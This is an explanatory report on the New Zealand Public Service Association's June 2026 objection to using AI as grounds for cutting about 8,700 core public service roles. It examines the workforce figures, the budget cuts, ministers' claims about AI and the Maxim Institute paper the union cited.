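# The New Zealand Public Service Association's warning against using AI to justify public service job cuts

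## Who are the public servants in dispute, and how many are there?

On 4 June 2026 the Public Service Association (PSA), New Zealand's largest trade union, told the government to stop using artificial intelligence (AI) as an excuse to sack public servants. Two weeks earlier ministers had announced that they would cut the core public service by about 8,700 roles, to about 55,000, by mid-2029, partly by making wider use of AI. The PSA (2026) accepted that AI can make public servants more productive, but said no country had evidence that it could replace them on this scale.

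### The union

The Public Service Association Te Pūkenga Here Tikanga Mahi (PSA) says it represents more than 95,000 workers in central government, state-owned enterprises, local councils, health and community organisations. Members elect delegates in their workplaces, and a congress of delegates meets every two years to set the union's direction. The PSA belongs to the New Zealand Council of Trade Unions, the national union federation.

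Most PSA members work outside the departments that the job target covers. The Public Service Commission's *Meeting with Public Service Association* (2023), a briefing for the minister, lists 86,825 members in April 2023, about 40% of them in the public service. A union paper attached to the briefing gives figures of over 92,000 members and 38%. By either count, about 35,000 members worked in the public service, roughly half of the departments' staff at the time. Fifteen unions had members in the public service, but the vast majority of unionised public servants belonged to the PSA.

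Two national secretaries lead the PSA. Duane Leo, a former organiser based in Auckland, has held the post since 2022. Fleur Fitzsimons, previously the union's solicitor and an assistant secretary, joined him later, as Inside Government's *New National Secretary for PSA* reported. She had also been a Wellington city councillor and took leave from the union in 2023 to stand for Parliament. Fitzsimons spoke for the union on 4 June, and Leo did so three weeks later in *Poll* (2026), a PSA release about public opinion on the plan.

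The union objected to staff limits before the argument about AI began. In its December 2023 paper, which the Public Service Commission attached to its briefing, the PSA opposed both job cuts and any cap on the workforce. It said an earlier cap, in force from 2008 to 2017, had caused spending on contractors and consultants to double and led agencies to leave positions vacant to save money. The union described itself as optimistic about technology, but complained that the government's interim guidance on AI did not consider the effects on workers and jobs. It would very probably have opposed a limit of 55,000 whatever reason ministers gave.

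### The core public service

The legal meaning of "public servant" in New Zealand is narrower than the everyday one, which often covers anyone on a state payroll. According to the Public Service Commission's *State of the Public Service* (2025), the public service in June 2025 consisted mainly of 34 departments and five smaller departmental agencies. Police, the Defence Force, state schools and most Crown entities belong to the wider "state services". Crown entities, such as Health New Zealand, are state-owned organisations run by separate boards. Central government is wider still and also includes universities, courts and state-owned companies. The public sector consists of central government and councils.

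The whole public sector employed about 477,400 people in 2025, nearly a fifth of all workers in the country, according to the Public Service Commission's regularly updated page *Workforce size*. The job target applies only to the core public service, which employs roughly one in eight of those people. It does not cover teachers, doctors, nurses, other Health New Zealand staff, police or defence personnel, ministers said in *Public service to be overhauled* (2026), a release from the National Party, the main governing party.

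The core public service includes more than head office staff. In June 2025 its departments employed 5,199 call centre workers, 3,596 case managers and 1,497 customs and quarantine officers, along with prison officers, social workers and park rangers. The Public Service Commission counted about 43% of the staff in Wellington, the capital. Policy analysts, whom critics of bureaucracy tend to have in mind, were only 5.7% of the workforce, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *The push for a smaller public service* (2026).

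Politicians usually divide this workforce into a front line, which deals directly with the public, and a back office of support and policy staff. Paul Goldsmith, the minister for the public service, claimed in May 2026 that back-office and support functions had grown significantly faster than front-line roles between 2017 and 2023, according to interest.co.nz's *Public Service transformation*. There is no official data series to check this claim against. The Public Service Commission has no formula for sorting staff into the two groups and has given departments no guidance on it, according to its *OIA 2026 0196 Information request regarding definition of a government department* (2026), a reply under the Official Information Act, the law on access to government records. Departments choose their own labels. For example, the Department of Conservation reported "frontline" and "backbone" staff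 in 2021 but "field-based" and "office-based" staff in 2024, according to the letter that prompted the reply, the McGuinness Institute think tank's *Request for information on the definition of a government department* (2026).

Occupations give a rough substitute, and they lend Goldsmith some support. The researchers at Victoria University of Wellington found many of the newer roles in information technology, legal services, human resources, procurement, finance and management. Comparisons over time are shaky, however, because departments relabel jobs. Between 2013 and 2017 the number of "information professionals" rose by 37%, and the State Services Commission's *Public Service Workforce Data 2017* (2017) put the increase down to reclassification at two ministries. (The State Services Commission was the earlier name of the Public Service Commission.)

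### Who controls the numbers

Nicola Willis, the finance minister, leads on departmental budgets with advice from the Treasury, the government's economic and financial ministry. Each agency has a baseline, the yearly operating budget it can count on unless ministers change it. A baseline cut therefore recurs every year, and an agency that spends most of its money on salaries can rarely manage one without losing staff.

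Goldsmith holds two posts relevant to the dispute, minister for the public service and minister for digitising government. Judith Collins resigned from both on 7 April 2026, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Resignation of Ministers* (2026). The Gazette's *Appointment of Ministers* (2026) named Goldsmith to them the next day, six weeks before the job target became public.

The Public Service Commissioner, Sir Brian Roche, employs the chief executives of departments, who employ everyone else, so ministers do not dismiss public servants directly. Roche's office, the Public Service Commission, also sets standards of conduct, collects the workforce data and advises ministers on how to organise departments. In the Commission's December 2025 briefing, Roche listed slow uptake of AI and a large number of very small agencies among the risks in the existing model.

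### Staff numbers from 2017 to 2026

The Public Service Commission counts staff in full-time equivalents (FTE). In its *Data drilldown*, a full-time employee counts as 1 and an employee on 60% of full-time hours as 0.6. The number of people is always somewhat higher than the FTE figure. In June 2017, 48,871 employees made up 47,252 FTE. The Commission told an enquirer in *OIA 2026 0078 Information request regarding headcount figures by department* (2026) that it holds no count of people for December 2025, the starting point of the job target. The 8,700 is therefore an amount of full-time work, and the number of people who fill those roles is probably a little larger.

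The 2017 figure below comes from the State Services Commission and the later ones from the Public Service Commission. The last column shows the difference from the 55,000 target.

| End of | FTE staff | Against 55,000 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 47,252 | −7,748 |
| June 2023 | 63,117 | +8,117 |
| December 2023 | 65,699 | +10,699 |
| June 2024 | 63,537 | +8,537 |
| June 2025 | 62,654 | +7,654 |
| December 2025 | 63,657 | +8,657 |
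| March 2026 | 64,535 | +9,535 |
| June 2026 | 63,912 | +8,912 |

Goldsmith's statement that the public service grew from 47,000 to more than 65,000 matches the 39% rise from June 2017 to December 2023. Most of that growth took place under Labour, although the peak came about a month after the present coalition took office. The PSA told ministers in 2023 that the workforce had stayed largely constant relative to the population, including since 2017. That cannot be right for the core public service, because the population grew by far less than 39% in those years. A little of the growth came from reclassification. The Public Service Commission pointed out that the Security Intelligence Service, for instance, was added to the departmental count only in 2018.

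The 2017 data also include an early case of technology replacing office work. Clerical and administrative workers fell from 18.3% of staff in 2007 to 8.4% in 2017, and the State Services Commission thought better information systems were probably the reason. Total staff still grew from 44,500 FTE in 2013 to 47,252 in 2017.

Reports from 2026 give three different sizes for the workforce, each correct for its date: 63,700 in December 2025, 64,500 in March 2026 and 64,000 in June 2026. Ministers speaking on 19 May measured the target from December, presumably because the March count was not yet out. The Commission had published the December count on 19 March, and with a similar delay the March count would not have appeared until June. The ministers' "8,700 fewer" would have been about 9,500 from the March count and 8,900 from the June count. The union's figure rose from 8,700 in its 4 June statement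 to 9,000 in its 25 June release, apparently through rounding.

Public service staff numbers often rise in the September and December quarters and typically fall in the March and June quarters, according to the Public Service Commission. The drop of 622 FTE between March and June 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the new cuts had begun. The rise of 877 FTE in the previous quarter went against the usual pattern. Comparing June with June removes the seasonal effect, and on that basis the public service grew by 1,258 FTE, or 2.0%, in the year to June 2026.

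### The cuts of 2023 to early 2026

The workforce had already been through one round of cuts when ministers proposed to shrink it in May 2026. The coalition came to power in late 2023 promising to move resources from bureaucracy to the front line. The public broadcaster RNZ (2024) reported that in December 2023 Willis set out to save NZ$1.5 billion a year and asked agencies to reduce spending by 6.5% or 7.5%. Some small ministries lost a large part of their staff. The Ministry for Pacific Peoples planned to cut more than half of its full-time roles, 32 of them occupied and 31 vacant.

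The total number of jobs cut was also disputed. RNZ asked 113 public organisations about their cuts and calculated a net loss of 9,520 roles by the end of 2024. Roche said he had heard 2,000, and Willis called RNZ's tally wrong. Crimp (2025), in *How many public sector jobs have really been axed?*, examined the difference. RNZ had included Crown entities, and the core public service accounted for 5,247 of the lost roles. At least 1,090 of those had been vacant, leaving at most 4,157 that were filled. The Commission's data showed a net fall of 2,731 FTE between December 2023 and December 2024. Further vacancies probably explain some of the remaining gap, because several agencies with large cuts, including the Ministry of Social Development with about 900, had not said how many of the roles were vacant. The economist Brad Olsen told RNZ (2024) that as many as a third of the roles in such tallies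 had been vacant.

Whether to count a vacant post depends partly on the purpose of the count. Collins, then the public service minister, argued that no one lost a job when a department abolished a vacant role. Of the academics Crimp interviewed, one thought it legitimate to include vacancies, while another called them "paper abstracts" that do not exist until someone is doing the work. The figure for people who did lose their jobs is firmer. Departments paid 865 workers NZ$48.8 million in redundancy, an average of about NZ$56,000 each, according to the PSA's *Toll on public service coming clearer*, which drew on workforce data from October 2024. The total was the highest since 2010.

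Even so, the public service had 540 more FTE in December 2025 than in June 2023, largely because departments added almost 2,600 FTE in the second half of 2023. The first cuts therefore mainly undid recent hiring. Willis said in a statement published in Inside Government's *New spending data reflects downsized public sector* that in the year to June 2024 the public service first grew under the previous government, then shrank by 3.3% under her own. The workforce fell by 2,042 FTE, or 3.1%, from its peak in December 2023 to December 2025.

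Restructuring also creates posts. The Department of Conservation abolished 257 permanent positions, of which 114 were vacant, and set up 133 new ones, for a net loss of 124 by RNZ's count. Departments began to grow again in mid-2025, partly because the government had funded them to. In the year to June 2026 the Department of Corrections grew by 356 FTE, the Ministry of Education by 350, Inland Revenue by 349 and the Ministry of Social Development by 309. The Public Service Commission attributed the increases to recruitment and lower staff turnover in prisons, learning support in schools, tax compliance work and service delivery. Over the same year the Ministry of Health shrank by 15.8% and the Treasury by 10.3%, but both are small agencies and together lost only 176 FTE.

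Departments made much deeper cuts to contractors and consultants, who are not included in the staff count. Operating spending on them fell from NZ$912 million in 2022/23 to NZ$353 million in 2024/25, then rose by a quarter to NZ$442 million in 2025/26.

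## What did the government announce in May 2026, and what was AI meant to do?

Nicola Willis announced the plan on 19 May 2026 in a speech to Business North Harbour, an Auckland business association, nine days before the Budget. She and Paul Goldsmith issued a joint statement the same day. According to The Star's *New Zealand foreshadows job cuts in tight pre-election budget* (2026), a general election was due on 7 November, debt was rising, and two ratings agencies had downgraded their outlook for the country in March and April.

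In the statement, which the National Party published, the ministers set three goals: to reduce the number of government agencies, to digitise public-facing services and back-office work, and to return staff numbers to "historic norms". AI came under the second goal. To push agencies towards all three, the ministers would limit operating budgets with a "sinking lid", which falls each year.

### The job target

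To reach 55,000 staff, the core public service would have to lose 8,700 of about 63,700 roles, or 13.7%. The ministers called the target "in-principle" and said it would bring the core public service from 1.2% of the population back to about 1%. When interest.co.nz asked whether the government had considered other figures, Willis said staff numbers had been at or below 1% of the population in 22 of the past 33 years, including under Labour governments.

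Ministers expected part of the fall of 8,700 roles to come from natural attrition, in which departments do not replace people who leave. Christopher Luxon, the prime minister, acknowledged that there would also be job losses, but Willis gave no plan for deciding who would lose their jobs. Newsday, however, carried an Associated Press report that the government would "lay off" nearly 9,000 workers.

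### The budget cuts

The government cut most agencies' baselines by 2% from July 2026 and planned to cut another 5% from July 2027 and a further 5% from July 2028. The table shows the expected savings from the two later cuts, as listed in the New Zealand Treasury's *Summary of Initiatives* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 May.

| Year beginning July | Total cut in force | Savings from the 5% cuts (NZ$ million) |
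|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2% | 0 |
| 2027 | 7% | 393 |
| 2028 | 12% | 786 |
| 2029 | 12% | 786 |

The 5% cuts would save NZ$1,965 million over the period and the 2% cut NZ$424 million. The total is NZ$2,389 million, given in the speech as "NZ$2.4 billion". The 5% cuts, which begin after the election, therefore account for more than four-fifths of the savings.

The Treasury adds the three successive cuts of 2%, 5% and 5% to reach 12%. If each cut applied only to the money left after the previous one, the total would be 11.6% (1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.116). The Treasury's yearly amounts are consistent with adding the cuts, because the saving doubles when the second 5% cut begins, so both 5% cuts must apply to the same base. The Treasury calls this an "eligible base of discretionary spending", which is smaller than an agency's whole budget. A 5% cut worth NZ$393 million implies a base of about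 NZ$7.9 billion across all the agencies concerned.

The Ministry of Social Development, which pays welfare benefits, is exempt from the 2% cut but faces the largest of the later cuts, at NZ$470 million, almost a quarter of the total. Over the three cuts, Inland Revenue, the tax department, loses NZ$260 million and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment loses NZ$225 million.

The government exempted law and order, health, education, defence and intelligence agencies from the budget cuts, along with Oranga Tamariki, the ministry for children. The education exemption does not cover universities or other tertiary education.

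### Two separate instruments

The job target and the budget cuts apply to different sets of organisations. The Department of Corrections, Oranga Tamariki and the Ministry of Justice, for example, are exempt from the budget cuts, but their staff still count towards the 55,000 target. The Treasury says in a footnote that exempt core departments "will be part of the reduction in full-time equivalents". The cut to the culture ministry's budget, meanwhile, extends to the New Zealand Symphony Orchestra, the national museum and RNZ, whose employees are not core public servants.

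The PSA overlooked this difference when it claimed that the plan would remove 23.4% of jobs in the agencies without an exemption, a figure reported in HRD's *New Zealand to axe 8,700 jobs in massive public service overhaul*. The union had assumed that exempt departments would lose no staff. Its figure could still be close, or even too low. Corrections and the Ministry of Education were among the fastest-growing departments in the year to June 2026, and for every role an exempt department adds, another department has to lose one more.

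The budget cuts also do not depend on AI. Cabinet fixed the amounts first and left agencies to work out how to save the money. If a department buys an AI tool that saves no time, its budget is still cut by the same amount and it has to find the savings elsewhere. For the two 5% cuts, the Treasury lists merging back-office functions, consolidating property, scaling back lower-value programmes and reducing staff. AI is not on the list, although the Treasury describes the aim of the wider programme as a "digitally-enabled" public service.

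Agencies' plans for the first 2% were similarly ordinary. The Ministry for Primary Industries, which covers farming, fisheries and biosecurity, expected to save on contracts, property, digital services and support functions. The Ministry for Women stopped funding a taskforce on the gender pay gap.

According to the New Zealand Treasury's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026), the Budget 2026 spending package already includes the savings from all three cuts. A later government that cancelled the 5% cuts would have to find almost NZ$2 billion elsewhere or borrow it.

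### Fewer departments

Willis promised to "significantly reduce" the number of agencies over three to five years but did not say how many would remain. She compared New Zealand's 39 departments and ministries with 16 in Australia, 24 in the United Kingdom and about 12 in Finland, according to 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced*. The comparison with Australia is loose because Australian states run many services through their own departments.

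Her model was the new Ministry of Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport, a merger the government had announced the year before. It combines the ministries for housing, transport and the environment with part of the Department of Internal Affairs. Other agencies would have to propose ways to merge their public-facing work using shared technology. Luxon saw the most duplication in back-office functions such as IT and accounts payable.

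### What ministers said AI would do

Willis said the public service had been "scared of AI" for too long and slow to move to the cloud. The Government Chief Digital Officer, who oversees departments' spending on technology, would move payroll, human resources and case management systems to the cloud. He would also make the use of AI "a basic expectation for all public entities".

The ministers gave modest examples. Willis cited an AI scribe, a tool that drafts clinical notes, in hospital emergency departments, and said her own staff had used AI "to great effect". According to The Spinoff's *Nicola Willis cuts jobs, loves AI, hates NZ First* (2026), Goldsmith said he asked Microsoft's assistant Copilot for the arguments for and against a proposal, and that it "gets you thinking". In all three cases AI helps someone who stays in the job. The job target also excludes hospital staff, so replacing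 them with the scribe would not count towards it.

Willis came closer to describing replacement in an interview quoted in *Politics Blog*, a live blog on the news site Stuff (Ellis, 2026). She said departments could automate "mundane tasks", and that AI could partly take on payroll, human resources, administration and replies to Official Information Act requests. She said front-line work would still need people, supported by better digital tools.

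Neither minister said how many of the 8,700 roles AI would make unnecessary. The joint statement listed four ways to reduce staff: digitisation, mergers, simpler systems and processes, and natural attrition. In the speech, Willis gave a similar list that included "accelerating uptake of digital tech". Ellis summed up the plan as an instruction to departments to replace staff with AI, which is more than the ministers had said.

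The government gave little more detail when questioned in the following days. When Labour MP Reuben Davidson asked which roles AI would replace, Goldsmith said the government would work through this over the next three years and was preparing an AI workforce plan, according to interest.co.nz's *As the Government sheds public servants and develops an AI workforce plan*. Asked for evidence that AI could safely do public service work at scale, he said it depended on the role and that parts of the public sector already used AI. Paul James, the chief digital officer, had said in February that AI would "absolutely" drive down costs, but that this would take a while and there was little data yet on the savings.

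The Public Service Commission had no detailed plan for its own office either. After the Budget, someone asked it under the Official Information Act what AI it was considering for the next year and whether this would reduce staff. It replied in *OIA 2026 0133 Information request regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the information did not exist, because it had not yet made specific decisions on how to carry out the reforms.

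Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior law lecturer at the University of Auckland, told interest.co.nz that using AI to justify a much smaller public service was "an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary supporting evidence". He was also concerned about accountability. Officials who make mistakes answer to managers, employment law and, in serious cases, the criminal law, but the government had not explained who would answer for an AI system's mistakes. In *AI is just a distraction in the public service discussion* (2026), the broadcaster Heather du Plessis-Allan called the debate about cutting jobs to make way for AI embarrassing and blamed Willis for starting it.

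### The government's case

The ministers mainly argued that the public service had grown beyond what the country could afford. The number of public servants had increased almost three times as fast as the labour force between 2017 and 2023. Goldsmith accepted that the Covid-19 pandemic had made some of this growth necessary, but said New Zealand could not sustain administration that grew faster than "the productive economy".

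Willis said most of the growth had been in the back office, with "ballooning costs for policy analysts and consultancy invoices", according to 1News' *Election-year clash over job cuts*. There are roughly 3,600 policy analysts, so even if departments had hired all of them after 2017, they would account for only about a fifth of the growth in staff to the 2023 peak.

A second argument was about the quality of services. Willis described much of the back office as "an eighties relic", with old systems and slow processes that were too often about "box-ticking". She said businesses and households already used AI every day, as did parts of the public sector, but other parts had fallen behind. On this view, the budget cuts force change on agencies that would otherwise put it off. The argument does not depend on AI replacing particular workers, but it does depend on agencies responding to a shortage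 of money by modernising instead of doing less.

The ministers also promised to spend the NZ$2.4 billion saved on health, schools, infrastructure, defence and police. The savings average NZ$597 million a year, over a third of all the savings and extra revenue in the Budget. New health spending alone averages NZ$1.46 billion a year, which supports the claim that ministers were giving priority to health, although the public service cuts could pay for only part of the increase.

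In an interview the next morning, Willis said the government had not modelled how the cuts would affect the number of people receiving benefits, according to 1News' *'We can't just stay still'*. She expected many departing public servants to find "exciting jobs in the private sector". She also rejected a direct link between earlier public service cuts and rising benefit numbers in Wellington, and attributed the rise to high interest rates and the economic downturn.

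### First reactions

Supporters of a smaller state welcomed the plan, and some wanted it to go further. Oliver Hartwich, executive director of the New Zealand Initiative, a public policy think tank, called its substance "precisely right", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Think tank supports cuts, union fears loss of crucial services*. He also wanted the government to reduce the number of ministerial portfolios, which he put at 82. David Seymour, leader of ACT, a smaller party in the governing coalition, said the reduction was slower than his party had campaigned for. The Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group for lower spending, said 55,000 staff should be "the halfway mark, not the finish line", because the public service had managed with about 47,000 in 2017.

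Chris Hipkins, the Labour leader, said the government could not remove so many people without reducing front-line services. He objected to using an "arbitrary" headcount as the measure of success, but not to technology or a more integrated public service, and he conceded that integration might eliminate some jobs, according to Coughlan, Ensor and Pearse (2026), in *Willis’ public service cuts to save $2.4b, 8700 jobs to go*. The Green Party compared the plan to Elon Musk's cuts to the United States government.

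The PSA's Duane Leo said on the day of the speech, more than two weeks before the union's statement of 4 June, that Willis was using AI to justify job losses and that the plan was "not genuine in terms of improving services". He argued that linking AI to staff cuts "turns technology into a threat rather than a tool", and said that no one could automate a social worker's visit to a vulnerable child or replace a biosecurity officer with a chatbot. Willis agreed about social workers, and the ministry for children is exempt from the budget cuts. The biosecurity example is more telling, because the Ministry for Primary Industries has no exemption and stands to lose NZ$217 million over the three cuts.

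The plan also divided the coalition. Winston Peters, the foreign minister and leader of New Zealand First, said on 19 May that all embassies would stay and that "everything is going to stay the same" at his ministry. The next day Willis told Parliament that the foreign ministry was exempt from the 2% cut but not from the later ones (Coughlan, 2026, *Labour hints Peters' team's reprieve from cuts could imperil $2.4b savings goal*). The government had not made this exemption clear in its material on the day of the speech.

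Barbara Edmonds, Labour's finance spokesperson, suggested that Willis would fall short of the NZ$2.4 billion in savings if Peters got his way. The foreign ministry's share is NZ$143 million, about 6% of the total, so exempting it would leave most of the savings in place. Peters also raised a doubt that applied to every agency, saying it was "knucklehead stuff" to treat this Budget as settling spending for four years when there would be an election in November and another Budget the following year. Willis replied that the Treasury had judged Cabinet's decisions firm enough to count the savings.

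## What did the union say on 4 June 2026, and does the report it cited support it?

On the day ministers announced the job target, the PSA (2026) said AI would not fill the gap and added, "Just ask the experts", without naming any. On 4 June, the Maxim Institute, an Auckland think tank, released a discussion paper on AI in government, and the union based a statement on it the same day. Fleur Fitzsimons said "even a conservative think tank" now agreed with the union that ministers should slow down and "stop treating AI as a shortcut to slash jobs".

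### The union's claims about AI

The charge that AI was a shortcut to job cuts was not new. At a protest in Wellington in May, Fitzsimons had called the plan to replace public servants with AI "chaos dressed up as strategy", according to 1News' *Hundreds gather in Wellington for PSA protest against proposed cuts* (2026). Ministers had themselves linked AI to the cuts, but the union simplified their plan when it spoke of "sacking 8,700 workers and hoping AI fills the gap". AI was only one of the means they had listed, and a department can cut jobs without sacking anyone by not replacing people who retire. Before Willis spoke on 19 May, the PSA (2026) had warned that up to 10,000 people would lose their jobs, but it lowered the figure to around 9,000 later that day.

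The union also acknowledged that AI can make public servants more productive, and said "we welcome that". This fits its response to an incident in March 2026, when a Health New Zealand manager threatened mental health staff in the Rotorua Lakes district with disciplinary action if they used free tools such as ChatGPT to write patients' notes. The union blamed the pressure on staff and called for investment instead of threats, according to Scoop's *Threats Won’t Fix Health NZ’s AI Problem, Investment Will*.

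However, the concession makes the union's case harder to argue. If AI lets an office do the same work in fewer hours, the government can either improve services with the time saved or employ fewer people. The union wants better services and ministers want at least part of the gain as savings, and evidence about what AI can do will not settle that disagreement.

The union's best-known claim, made in June, is that no country has evidence that AI can replace public sector workers on the scale the government is "betting on". In May the union had said that no government anywhere had replaced workers at this scale with AI, according to Waatea News' *#budget2026* (2026). A single counterexample would disprove that earlier claim about the past. The June claim is about what AI can do, so a lack of precedents is weaker support for it, especially while the technology is improving quickly. The "scale"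 is also unclear, because ministers never gave AI's share of the 8,700 roles. The PSA (2026) was still using the June wording in October.

In May the union backed the claim with examples of work that AI cannot do: inspecting cargo at the border, looking after forests and backcountry land, and coordinating the response to storms. These jobs do need people, but Willis had already accepted that about front-line work, and the examples do not cover the office tasks she wanted to automate.

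Fitzsimons also accused the government of "gutting IT teams" just when it should be investing in them. She gave no figures, but the plan did make such cuts likely, because IT was among the functions that Luxon considered duplicated. Wray reported in *New Zealand government needs a digital ‘reset’, rapid review finds* that a review initiated by Sir Brian Roche had found the government's system for digital delivery was not working effectively. According to interest.co.nz's *Unpacking AI*, the government planned to change its digital agency after a damning report on why the country was falling behind on AI. These weaknesses support both the union's case for keeping skilled staff and ministers' case for reorganising them.

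The union said the government had neither a proper roadmap for AI nor the training to go with it. The government had a Public Service AI Framework, a set of principles for departments, and Goldsmith had said an AI workforce plan was on the way. But the government had not published a plan for which work AI would take over and when.

Events at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment support the union's complaint. Pennington (2026) reports in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that the ministry abandoned work on an AI policy in March 2026, the same month it received a recommendation to use AI "across all common processes". It also began its first trial of AI for drafting ministers' replies to letters from the public. The ministry had asked staff for their views on the policy but did not tell them it had dropped the work. These events became public only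 in December, so the union could not have relied on them in June, and they concern one ministry, though a very large one.

The union had its own figures on training from a survey it published in April 2025. The PSA (2025) found that 55% of respondents worked in places that used AI and 45% used it themselves, but only 12% said they had received training. Of those who used AI, 94% had started on their own initiative. More than 900 members took part, according to RNZ (2025). The survey covered community services as well as government, and it was more than a year old by June 2026. It is good evidence that training lagged behind use, but it does not show that there was no training.

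Fitzsimons's last claim was that the push for automated decisions in welfare, justice and health was "a direct threat to Māori data sovereignty". Māori are New Zealand's indigenous people, and the term means their rights over the collection, ownership and use of data about them. Fitzsimons called this data "taonga", a treasure. Official guidance for the government's digital workforce also describes it as taonga, protected under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The union and the government therefore agreed on the principle. Whether a particular system threatens Māori data sovereignty depends on what data it uses and who controls that data, which the union did not discuss. Pennington reported that staff at the business ministry had raised the same concern about their employer's use of AI.

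### What the Maxim Institute paper argues

In *Algorithmic Government*, Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) compare how the governments of New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and the United States use AI. They ask the same questions about each country: what the government wants from AI, where it uses it, what rules and skills it has, and whether AI is moving from supporting decisions to making them. They worked from published research, official documents and news, mostly from 2022 to early 2026, and did no interviews or economic modelling.

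They look at the evidence through three "normative frames", or sets of values about what government is for.

- In the frame of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the main question is whether AI treats groups fairly and whether the people affected have a say.
- "Competitive national utility" means using AI to make the state more productive and capable.
- The conservative frame puts the rule of law, stable institutions and human responsibility first.

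These are simplified types, and real governments mix them. Henderson and Scrimgeour say they give more weight to utility and conservatism. They recommend "competitive national utility disciplined by conservative governance", with fairness between groups and the Treaty of Waitangi as limits on what the government may do.

The case that AI is useful is based on routine office work. Henderson and Scrimgeour cite a study of 250 uses of AI by European governments, most of them in service delivery and internal management and few in policy decisions. They also quote the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group's estimate that AI could cut costs by up to 35% over ten years in the areas where governments use it. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, estimated that generative AI could support activities that take up 41% of public sector time.

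Henderson and Scrimgeour say the consultancy's estimate does not prove that every agency will save that much, and that the 41% is not a claim about replacing jobs. The 41% also does not show how much time a tool saves on a task, which may be a few minutes or most of an hour. They also repeat the consultants' view that 70% of the effort in such projects goes into people and processes, so buying software is not enough.

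They warn of "post-democratic drift", in which decisions gradually move from people to systems that the public cannot examine. They set out four relationships between government and algorithms, each with its own safeguards.

| Relationship | How it works | Main risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government with algorithms | AI drafts or summarises and a person decides | Officials approve its output without thinking | Training, written reasons for important decisions, checks on when staff overrule the AI |
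| Government by algorithms | AI allocates, ranks or recommends at scale while people supervise | Nobody is clearly responsible | Limits on autonomy, transfer of hard cases to people, public registers, a right to challenge |
| Government of algorithms | Officials set rules for the systems | Rules without real power over suppliers | Audit rights, liability, independent oversight |
| Government through platforms | AI is built into service portals and identity systems | AI output shapes citizens' dealings with the state | Logs, clear disclosure, ways to put errors right |

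Henderson and Scrimgeour want important decisions to stay in the "with" category and government "by" algorithms to be exceptional. The important shift, from "with" to "by", can be hard to notice because an official may still sign every decision after the system has begun to do most of the reasoning.

### Automation bias and the proposed safeguards

Having an official sign off on an AI's recommendation may be a weak safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite signs that it is wrong. Henderson and Scrimgeour take this idea from the researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. An official short of time may treat the AI's advice as objective and stop looking for evidence against it. Officials may also follow advice selectively, when it matches a stereotype they already hold about the person, so a system that passes a fairness test can still contribute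 to unfair decisions.

Henderson and Scrimgeour's main remedy is a "cognitive forcing function", which makes people think before they see the AI's answer. An official would read the evidence and record a judgement before the system showed its recommendation. The system would also have to pass unusual or uncertain cases to a person. Managers would treat disagreement with the AI as a normal use of judgement, not as an error that staff have to justify.

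With this safeguard, an official assesses each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, so AI can save time on preparing the file but much less on the judgement itself. The scope for cutting staff is therefore smaller in the decisions where Henderson and Scrimgeour want the most protection. They accept that conservative governance involves some loss of productivity, but do not estimate how much. They also give no test results for the safeguard, and wonder whether people will be able to follow an AI system's reasoning well enough to improve on it.

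Their other recommendations are about control over the systems:

- **A public register of government AI.** It would list each system's purpose, data, supplier, level of autonomy and ways to seek redress. The model is Canada's register, which covers more than 400 systems from 42 institutions.
- **Stronger contracts.** The government should be able to move a model to another supplier, along with its training data and the numerical settings it has learned. It should also have the right to inspect and test systems independently, and suppliers should remain liable for design faults.
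- **Training in vigilance.** Staff should learn to question AI output, from trainers who are independent of the companies selling the tools. Henderson and Scrimgeour say training is not sufficient alone, so agencies also need to design work in a way that encourages independent judgement.
- **A Māori data audit.** An agency would check whether a system learns from Māori data, infers things about Māori identity, or controls access to resources in areas where the state's decisions affect Māori disproportionately. If so, it would have to involve Māori through more than ordinary consultation.

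### Where the paper supports the union

The union's position on decisions that affect people's rights is well supported. The union correctly quoted Henderson and Scrimgeour as wanting AI to be "an augmentation to, rather than a replacement for, human judgement" in such decisions. It applied this to the law on automated welfare decisions that Parliament had just passed under urgency. Henderson and Scrimgeour do not discuss that law, but welfare is one of the areas where they want strict limits.

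The report also supports the union on a roadmap and training and, less directly, on IT staff. It argues that New Zealand should plan its AI systems together instead of letting them "grow by accretion", a phrase the union quoted accurately. It also warns that a state without its own experts depends on suppliers whose products it cannot assess or replace. This is a good argument against cutting specialist teams, although the report does not examine whether the government was doing so.

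The union missed a passage that would have helped it, in which Henderson and Scrimgeour propose that an AI project should go ahead only if its sponsors can show concrete gains in capability and enforceable accountability. The government had fixed its savings before departments worked out what AI could contribute. Their test is for individual projects, not staff targets, but a minister who applied the same standard to the whole plan would have needed the evidence the union was asking for.

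### Where the union went further than the paper

Henderson and Scrimgeour do not discuss the 8,700 job cuts. They consulted their online sources in March 2026, before ministers announced the target. On the day of the release, Scrimgeour (2026) summarised the argument for the institute's website in *Algorithmic Government*, which does not mention the cuts either. The union itself made the call to stop using AI as a shortcut to job cuts, and Fitzsimons was wrong to attribute it to the think tank.

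"Slow down" is also not a fair summary of the report, because Henderson and Scrimgeour say their aim is "not to slow AI adoption for its own sake". They think governments have good reason to move fast, and they want AI to sort and route applications, extract evidence from documents, look for fraud, answer common questions and summarise public submissions. Much of this is the sort of administrative work that Willis had in mind. They want caution in decisions about rights and matters covered by the Treaty, and wider use elsewhere as long as monitoring and training keep up. A broadcast item linked from Maxim's website also simplified this, under the title "New research warns against government use of AI".

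The union had some basis for saying that the paper warns of AI replacing public servants, because one chapter has almost that title. But the chapter is about who makes decisions, not how many people have jobs. The union treated job losses and the loss of democratic control as one problem, though either can happen without the other. A department could keep everyone employed and still drift towards government by algorithms if its staff approved whatever the system recommended. It could also automate its payroll and employ fewer people without letting software make any decision about a citizen's rights.

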